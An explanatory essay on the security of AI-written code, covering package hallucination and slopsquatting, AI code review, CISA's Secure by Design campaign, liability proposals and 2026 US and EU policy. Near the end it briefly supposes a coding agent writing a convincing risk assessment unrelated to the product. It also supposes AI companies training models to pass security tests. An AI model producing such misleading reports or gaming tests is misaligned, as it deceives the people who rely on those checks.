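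Hughes acknowledges that a security tool connected through MCP is only as good as the data behind it. If a company connects its old, noisy scanners, he writes, they will annoy developers more than before because the false alarms will appear while they are writing code. The tool itself can also be compromised. Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, was one of the five projects that attackers compromised in March 2026, and Hughes says that any team that ran it during a three-day window probably exposed its passwords and keys. Connecting more security tools to an agent gives attackers more products to compromise. Plate and Compagna found that individuals had built 75% of the MCP servers they examined, often without a company's safeguards.

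### Can AI review AI?

Hughes hopes that one model can act as a "judge" of another's code and review thousands of proposed changes that people don't have time to read. Invented packages allow a simple test of this, because the reviewing model only has to classify a name as real or invented. Spracklen and colleagues tested four models on this task. Three were right more than 75% of the time, but the fourth, CodeLlama, tended to classify every name as valid.

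The researchers then had two models check their own package suggestions and try again, up to five times, whenever they judged a package invalid. The table compares the results with those of two other methods and with the Python results from *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. Each figure is the share of recommended packages that did not exist.

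| Method | DeepSeek 6.7B (2024) | CodeLlama 7B (2024) | Eight models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.1% | 26.3% | 24.7% |
| The model checks its own answer | 13.0% | 25.5% | 19.0% |
| The prompt includes relevant real packages | 12.2% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Retraining on valid answers | 2.7% | 10.3% | not reported |

Self-review helped least in every column. The 2026 result is even weaker than it looks, because the rate also fell to 19.3% without any review when the models always chose the likeliest next word. Giving the model real information worked better. Retraining worked best, but it cut DeepSeek's score on a standard programming test from 51.4% to 25.3%.

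Prompting a model again often fails because many invented packages recur. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes an agent that tries to avoid this by prompting again with more randomness when it detects an invented package, then switching to another model after several failures. More randomness may produce a different answer, but Spracklen and colleagues found that it also produces more invented packages, especially at the high settings the agent uses last.

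In the 2024 data, a separate reviewer model would probably have done better than the model that made the mistake, since 81% of invented names appeared in only one model's output. But among Churilov's five models, 42% of invented mentions involved a name that all five had made up, so the reviewer might well have suggested the same package. It might still spot the error when asked directly, but its opinion is less independent than it seems.

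A reviewer that works from memory has no information about a package an attacker uploaded yesterday. One that checks the registry will find the invoice package there and may accept it as genuine. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to block nonexistent names while the model is still generating its answer. This would be very useful before an attacker registers the name, but afterwards any method that treats the registry as its list of good packages will accept the attacker's package. To catch it, the reviewer has to read the package's code or judge its history.

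AI review has a much better record with ordinary vulnerabilities. Hughes reports that the security company AISLE found all 12 flaws that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed in January 2026. Three dated from the late 1990s. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. People had reviewed this code for decades, so the models clearly catch flaws that human reviewers miss. These results don't measure how often a model misses flaws in code that it or a similar model has just written.

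It is less clear how well AI can repair vulnerable code. In 2025 Hughes cited research in which AI-generated code became more vulnerable with each round of revision, even when the prompts asked for security. Mozilla's record month of fixes in 2026 shows that AI repair can work at scale, at least with expert staff. Chainguard says it fixes CVEs in two days on average and only 22% of the fixes need a person. But much of that work is rebuilding software with newer components, which is easier than correcting a flaw nobody has fixed before. Hughes's caution about automatic fixes still seems right for code without good tests.

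### The case for adopting AI early

Hughes writes that security "almost always functions as a laggard", trying to add protection to a technology after a company has already adopted it. He wants security teams to be among the early adopters of AI instead. Developers won't wait for them, and he cites a report in which the share of companies piloting AI agents rose from 37% to 65% in one quarter.

Slopsquatting supports half of this. An agent can choose and install a package in seconds, so a company that gives its developers agents this year but writes the rules next year leaves itself unprotected for a year. Security teams should therefore be involved from the start. But the two measures that would reliably stop the invoice package, an approved list and a vetted registry, are old ideas that don't need AI. A team can set rules for agents early and still take its time over buying AI security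 products, which Hughes also recommends.

His scheme also requires a security team. Someone vibe coding alone has nobody to approve packages or run a private registry, and is unlikely to know about either safeguard. That person depends almost entirely on the default settings of the tool and the registry.

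## Can Secure by Design make AI developers answer for the code their models write?

Since April 2023 CISA has been trying to move the burden of security from the people who use software to the companies that make it. Its Secure by Design campaign has three principles, which Hughes set out in Resilient Cyber's *Secure-by-Design (and Demand)* after CISA revised its guidance that October. Software makers should take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about flaws in their products, and have senior executives lead the work. CISA also wants products to be secure by default, meaning safe as delivered, without extra configuration or cost. Many companies publish "hardening guides" that explain how customers can make a product safe after they buy it. CISA would rather they shipped the safe version with a "loosening guide" that explains the risks of switching protections off.

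A coding assistant built this way would help vibe coders, who don't know which protections are missing. But CISA can only ask companies to take part, and in its 2023 statements on AI it asked them to secure their own products, not the code their models write.

### What the signers promised

In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary pledge covering business software. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* gives each signer a year to work towards seven goals:

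- get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which demands a second proof of identity besides a password
- reduce the use of default passwords that every copy of a product shares
- make at least one whole class of vulnerability rarer, such as SQL injection
- get more customers to install security patches
- publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws
- publish accurate CVE records, and do so promptly for serious flaws
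- give customers the logs they need to detect a break-in

Signers decide how to pursue each goal and for which products. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA neither enforces it nor checks what signers report.

The goal on classes of vulnerability is the closest to Hughes's worry about AI code. A company could meet it by making every database query in its products treat user input as data, as the safe version of Veracode's test function does. But the goal covers only the signer's own products, so an AI company that signed would be promising to keep SQL injection out of its own website and tools, not out of the programs its model writes for customers.

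### Securing the tool and securing its output

CISA extended its Secure by Design campaign to AI in August 2023. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring argued on the agency's behalf that AI is a type of software and has to meet the same standard. Their examples all concern the AI system itself. Opening a model file should not let an attacker run hidden code, and flaws in AI systems should get CVE entries like other software flaws. Later that year, CISA and its British counterpart, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published guidelines for AI developers. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the guidelines put the burden on the providers of AI components because users usually can't see or assess the risks.

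An AI company could follow all of this advice, fully protect its customers' accounts and source code, and still sell a coding assistant that writes unsafe database queries. Lai and Spring don't argue that CISA's first principle covers those queries. One could argue that it does, since people buy a coding assistant for its code and insecure code is a bad outcome for them, but that stretches the principle's wording.

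In a November 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Ji and colleagues proposed extending secure-by-design principles to AI models that write code. They point out that the job of checking this code falls mainly on users, and some users will always put speed first. They want AI developers to remove known vulnerable code from training data, test models for security as well as performance, and keep watching for insecure output after release. They say companies that build coding tools on top of the models should add automatic checks and suggest fixes. CISA and NIST, the US standards agency, would lead the effort.

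They also want the public leaderboards that rank coding models to include security scores. This is probably the easiest of their ideas to carry out and one of the best. Developers choose models partly by rank, so an AI company gains users by improving only its performance score, but may gain nothing by making the code its model writes safer.

The effect of a one-sentence security reminder in Wu and colleagues' test suggests that at least some of this is practical. Ji and colleagues concede that no correction to a model will work every time, because its output varies. The larger weakness is that they give AI companies no reason to comply. They propose extending a voluntary campaign, and Hughes had been arguing since 2023 that voluntary campaigns fail.

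### Why Hughes expects appeals to fail

In *Cybersecurity First Principles & Shouting Into the Void* (Resilient Cyber, 2023), Hughes noted that CISA's first Secure by Design paper used the word "should" more than 50 times. "You don't get what you ask for, you get what you tolerate", he wrote. He agreed with most of the advice, which security people had been giving for decades, and traced the idea of building security in to a 1972 US Air Force study.

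He attributes this to a market failure in cybersecurity, in which companies save money by leaving software insecure and other people pay for the damage. As an invented example, suppose a flaw would cost its maker $1 million to prevent. If attackers use it, customers lose $10 million and the maker loses $500,000. Prevention would save money overall if the chance of an attack were above about 10%, but the maker would lose money on it even if an attack were certain.

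As evidence that makers lose so little, Hughes cites Home Depot, Target and JP Morgan Chase as companies whose share prices suffered no lasting harm from breaches. He doesn't treat all losses as trivial, and later in 2023 he mentioned incidents at MGM Resorts, Clorox and Caesars that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of these companies use software rather than sell it, so their experience is only indirect evidence of how the market treats a company that sells a flawed product.

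Hughes turned to sellers in "Secure-by-Design Delusions", an essay published in Resilient Cyber in early 2025, soon after his CISA fellowship ended. His main example is Fortinet, a security company that signed the pledge. In 2024 attackers exploited several previously unknown flaws in its products, and US government agencies were among the victims. Fortinet was still the best-performing public cybersecurity company of the year, and its fourth-quarter revenue rose 17% to $1.66 billion. Hughes makes much the same point about Microsoft. The Fortinet case is good evidence that customers don't reliably punish insecure products, but we can't learn much about the pledge from it, because Fortinet had presumably designed most of those products before signing.

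Hughes also found that only 7.5% of the pledge's 283 signatories, or about 21 companies, had posted any progress report. Three-quarters of those were security companies, which profit from talking about security, leaving about five from the rest of the software industry.

The count is a little unfair. Signers had a year to report, so the first reports weren't due until May 2025. A company can also improve its products without writing a report. But nobody outside the company would know, and Hughes is right that CISA had no way to find out.

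He gives two other examples of weak schemes. CISA reported in early 2025 that just 2% of critical infrastructure organisations met its voluntary security goals. The US Defense Department let contractors certify their own compliance with a security standard, and several that claimed to comply suffered breaches. Their contracts required them to meet the standard, so their failures show that even a binding rule achieves little if nobody checks compliance, and any duty on AI companies would have the same problem.

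### Millions of software makers, a handful of model makers

In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, who ran CISA until January 2025, defends the campaign by comparing software with cars. She writes that we live in the "before seat belts" era of software. People blamed drivers for deaths caused by bad car design until Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* changed their minds. Now people blame users who fail to install updates. Ten of the 13 software defects that the research organisation MITRE called "unforgivable" in 2007 were still on its 2024 list of the most dangerous weaknesses.

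Easterly thinks software will improve once buyers demand it, and that the campaign can create that demand by teaching buyers what to ask. She doesn't claim that a pledge is enough by itself, but she cites its growth from 68 signers to more than 250 as evidence that companies have started to respond. Hughes also wants buyers to demand better software, but he doubts they will. Her comparison with cars arguably supports his view, since Congress passed a car safety law the year after Nader's book appeared, and federal rules required seat belts in new cars from 1968.

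Hughes has a different objection to the comparison with carmakers. He counts 12 to 15 major carmakers and fewer than 1,000 in all, compared with hundreds of thousands of software suppliers. Making cars takes factories and a lot of capital, while one person with a laptop can publish software, and AI now lets people do it with little or no training. Carmakers also know where their parts come from, whereas software companies build on open-source components, often written by anonymous authors. The npm registry alone holds about 30 million packages.

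This is a strong objection to any plan that depends on persuading or inspecting every software maker, but a much weaker one to rules for AI developers. If millions of new software makers get their code from a few companies' models, those companies are in roughly the position of the big carmakers, and one change to a popular model could make a very large number of programs safer. Hughes doesn't draw this conclusion, but he writes in a Resilient Cyber essay of June 3, 2026, that the most capable models come from a small number of rich companies that care about their reputations. He also warns that voluntary rules can't reach uncooperative developers of open models. Binding rules would also be hard to apply to some of those developers.

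In a Resilient Cyber essay of May 9, 2026, Hughes argues that AI is making every part of the market failure worse, and that "voluntary self-regulation has not and will not close these gaps". But both 2026 essays are mostly about models that help attackers find and exploit flaws. He doesn't ask AI companies in either essay to answer for insecure code that their models write.

It is therefore an inference that Hughes would support such a duty. It follows fairly naturally from his view that responsibility belongs with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, since an AI company knows far more about its model's weaknesses than a vibe coder does. But he also insists that people who use software should share liability, and he compares careless users to reckless drivers. That comparison seems to fit someone who puts unread code online and uses it to collect customers' data.

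### What would count as reasonable care?

In 2023, Hughes's preferred remedy was legal liability with a safe harbour, which protects companies that are attacked despite taking reasonable precautions. In *Software*, an early 2024 essay in Resilient Cyber, he examined a detailed version by Jim Dempsey, who lectures in law at the University of California, Berkeley. Under Dempsey's proposal, suppliers would always be liable for certain well-known mistakes. For other flaws, courts would ask whether the product was defective, as they do with other goods, and suppliers who had followed a recognised development process would be safe from claims over hard-to-detect flaws. A supplier would pay only if someone exploited the flaw and caused real damage.

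Suppose an online shop buys its website from a small firm that built it with a coding assistant, and an attacker uses SQL injection to steal the customers' details. The small firm would probably be liable, because SQL injection is an obvious candidate for the floor. The AI company probably wouldn't be, because it didn't supply the website. It would have to pay only if lawmakers treated generated code as its product, or if the small firm recovered its losses under its contract for the assistant. Recovery under the contract looks unlikely, since Dempsey notes that almost every software contract disclaims responsibility for defects.

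Liability could still affect AI companies indirectly. A firm that expects to pay damages for SQL injection flaws has a reason to choose the assistant that writes the fewest unsafe queries, if it can find out which one does. This is another argument for the security rankings that Ji and colleagues want.

Jeff Williams, who helped create a standard list of web security risks, called Dempsey's floor unworkable in LinkedIn remarks that Hughes quotes. Williams said every type of vulnerability includes some obvious cases and some that are "insanely complex", and he doesn't think it fair to blame a developer for the complex ones. MITRE's list has more than 900 types of weakness. Williams had already told ReversingLabs in 2023 that no single set of practices suits every project, and the investor Chris Romeo warned in the same article that early enforcement would turn security into box-ticking. Hughes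 told ReversingLabs that it isn't realistic to expect the industry to police itself at the expense of profit.

A badly drafted rule could hurt small firms and open-source volunteers most, because they can't afford lawyers or outside audits. A rule aimed at large AI companies would avoid much of that harm. It could also define reasonable care more narrowly than a rule for all software, for example as testing each model for common flaws, publishing the results and turning security instructions on by default. AI companies might train their models to pass the tests, so regulators would need to keep changing the tests.

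### Does AI make secure software cheap?

Jack Cable helped lead Secure by Design at CISA and now runs Corridor, a company that sells security for AI coding. He testified to Congress on June 4, 2026 that rewriting old code to remove whole classes of flaw once took years and millions of dollars, but with AI takes weeks and thousands of dollars (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

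His favourite example is memory safety. Suppose a program receives a message three bytes long and tries to read a fourth byte. In an older language such as C, it may read whatever lies next in the computer's memory, which could be part of a password. Ordinary code in Rust, a newer language, can't do that. The program either gets a result showing that there is no fourth byte or stops. Cable (2026), in *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, points to Android, where Google began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Memory flaws fell from 76% of the serious vulnerabilities reported in Android in 2019 to 35% in 2022, although Google cautions that other causes may have contributed. The protection also lasts, because even an attacker with a better AI model can't exploit a kind of flaw that the language rules out.

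If Cable is right about costs, the market failure shrinks. If preventing the invented flaw from before cost $10,000 instead of $1 million, the maker would profit from prevention whenever the chance of an attack was above 2%. Since attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities in the public catalogue, many makers might still not prevent a single flaw, but a rewrite that removes hundreds of flaws at once would easily pay for itself.

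Cable is less optimistic about new code. He told Congress that agents write safer code per line than people do, but that the volume of code outweighs the improvement. He gave no figures for the per-line claim. Corridor reports that 13% of agents' changes contain a vulnerability, and that giving an agent the right security information while it plans cuts vulnerabilities by 60%. That cut would cancel out a 2.5-fold increase in code, but Cable cites GitHub's fourteenfold increase in commits. Rewriting also does little for flaws that depend on a company's own rules, such as which employees may see which records.

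Cable therefore asked Congress to act rather than relying on the market. He wants it to encourage AI coding by the government and its contractors, and to require safeguards that stop common vulnerabilities as the model writes the code. His proposal comes closer to a binding duty for AI-written code than anything in Hughes's essays, though it would also create customers for Corridor.

Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that NCSC head Richard Horne said in a speech in San Francisco on March 24, 2026, that AI coding tools must be "designed and trained from the outset" so that they don't introduce or spread vulnerabilities. He sees vibe coding as a chance to replace human-written software that is "consistently vulnerable". NCSC research, reported in ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*, found that the number of defects per line has stayed about the same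 while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months. At that pace, the defect rate would have to fall by about 18% a year to keep the total number of defects constant.

Horne's colleague Dave Chismon published a list of safeguards on the same day, starting with models that write secure code by default. Others include AI review of all code and fixed rules that limit what a program can do even after an attacker gets in. Such rules are especially useful because they don't depend on the model getting the code right. But the NCSC, like CISA before it, was only asking for these safeguards, and it admitted in a blog post that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce", according to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*. This uncertainty makes a legal standard of care hard to write today.

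### The law in late 2026

The US campaign survives in a reduced form. The officials who led it resigned in April 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). CISA's acting director then told Cybersecurity Dive that its approach would "evolve" but the agency remained committed to the principles. Companies can still sign the pledge, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) reported 367 signers in June, 84 more than Hughes had counted.

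US policy on liability has moved away from what Hughes wanted. President Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy aimed to make developers liable for insecure products, but President Trump's strategy of March 2026 departs from that aim, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. Hughes had also hoped the government would buy only from suppliers that met security standards. The Trump administration has reversed a Biden-era plan for stricter rules on government suppliers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026).

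Trump's executive order on AI, signed on June 2, 2026, doesn't fill the gap because it is mainly about models that can find and exploit flaws. The order lets AI developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that an earlier draft had allowed 90. Hughes responded the next day that federal agencies got real deadlines while every important duty for companies remained voluntary. He thought this might work for the few leading AI companies, which already test their models heavily, but called 30 days "a little silly" because organisations take a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

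He also doubted that several agencies could set up a shared clearinghouse for vulnerabilities within 30 days. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, six weeks after the order, and Mayer Brown (2026) found that key questions about it remained open. A clearinghouse may help companies repair flawed code faster, but it gives AI developers no new reason to prevent the flaws. Experts at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, made a similar complaint in IST's *Rapid Reaction*. One called the order a missed opportunity and said the government needs to realign incentives.

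The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires manufacturers to design products securely, assess the risks and supply security updates for at least five years (Kemper, 2025, *When the Vibes Are Off*). The US has no general equivalent, but manufacturers selling in the EU must already report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most of the Act's other duties apply from December 2027.

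Hughes's May 2026 essay lists the Cyber Resilience Act among the European laws that he blames for slowing innovation, even though the Act replaces recommendations with requirements. He points to compliance costs above €50,000 for each high-risk AI system and to an American economy 41% larger than the EU's, while conceding that Europe's weak growth has other causes. The compliance figure relates to a different law, the EU AI Act, and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act had not taken effect when he wrote. He may be right that it will cost too much, but he hasn't shown it, and he offers no binding alternative for ordinary software beyond the liability scheme that Washington has dropped.

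The Act's duties fall on whoever sells the finished product. A founder who sells a vibe-coded app in Europe will have to assess the risks of code they have never read and keep the app secure for years. The company whose model wrote that code has to secure its own coding tool, but the Act doesn't clearly make the company responsible for the app. Kemper also warns that the founder can ask a coding agent to write the risk assessment, which may look convincing but bear no relation to the product.
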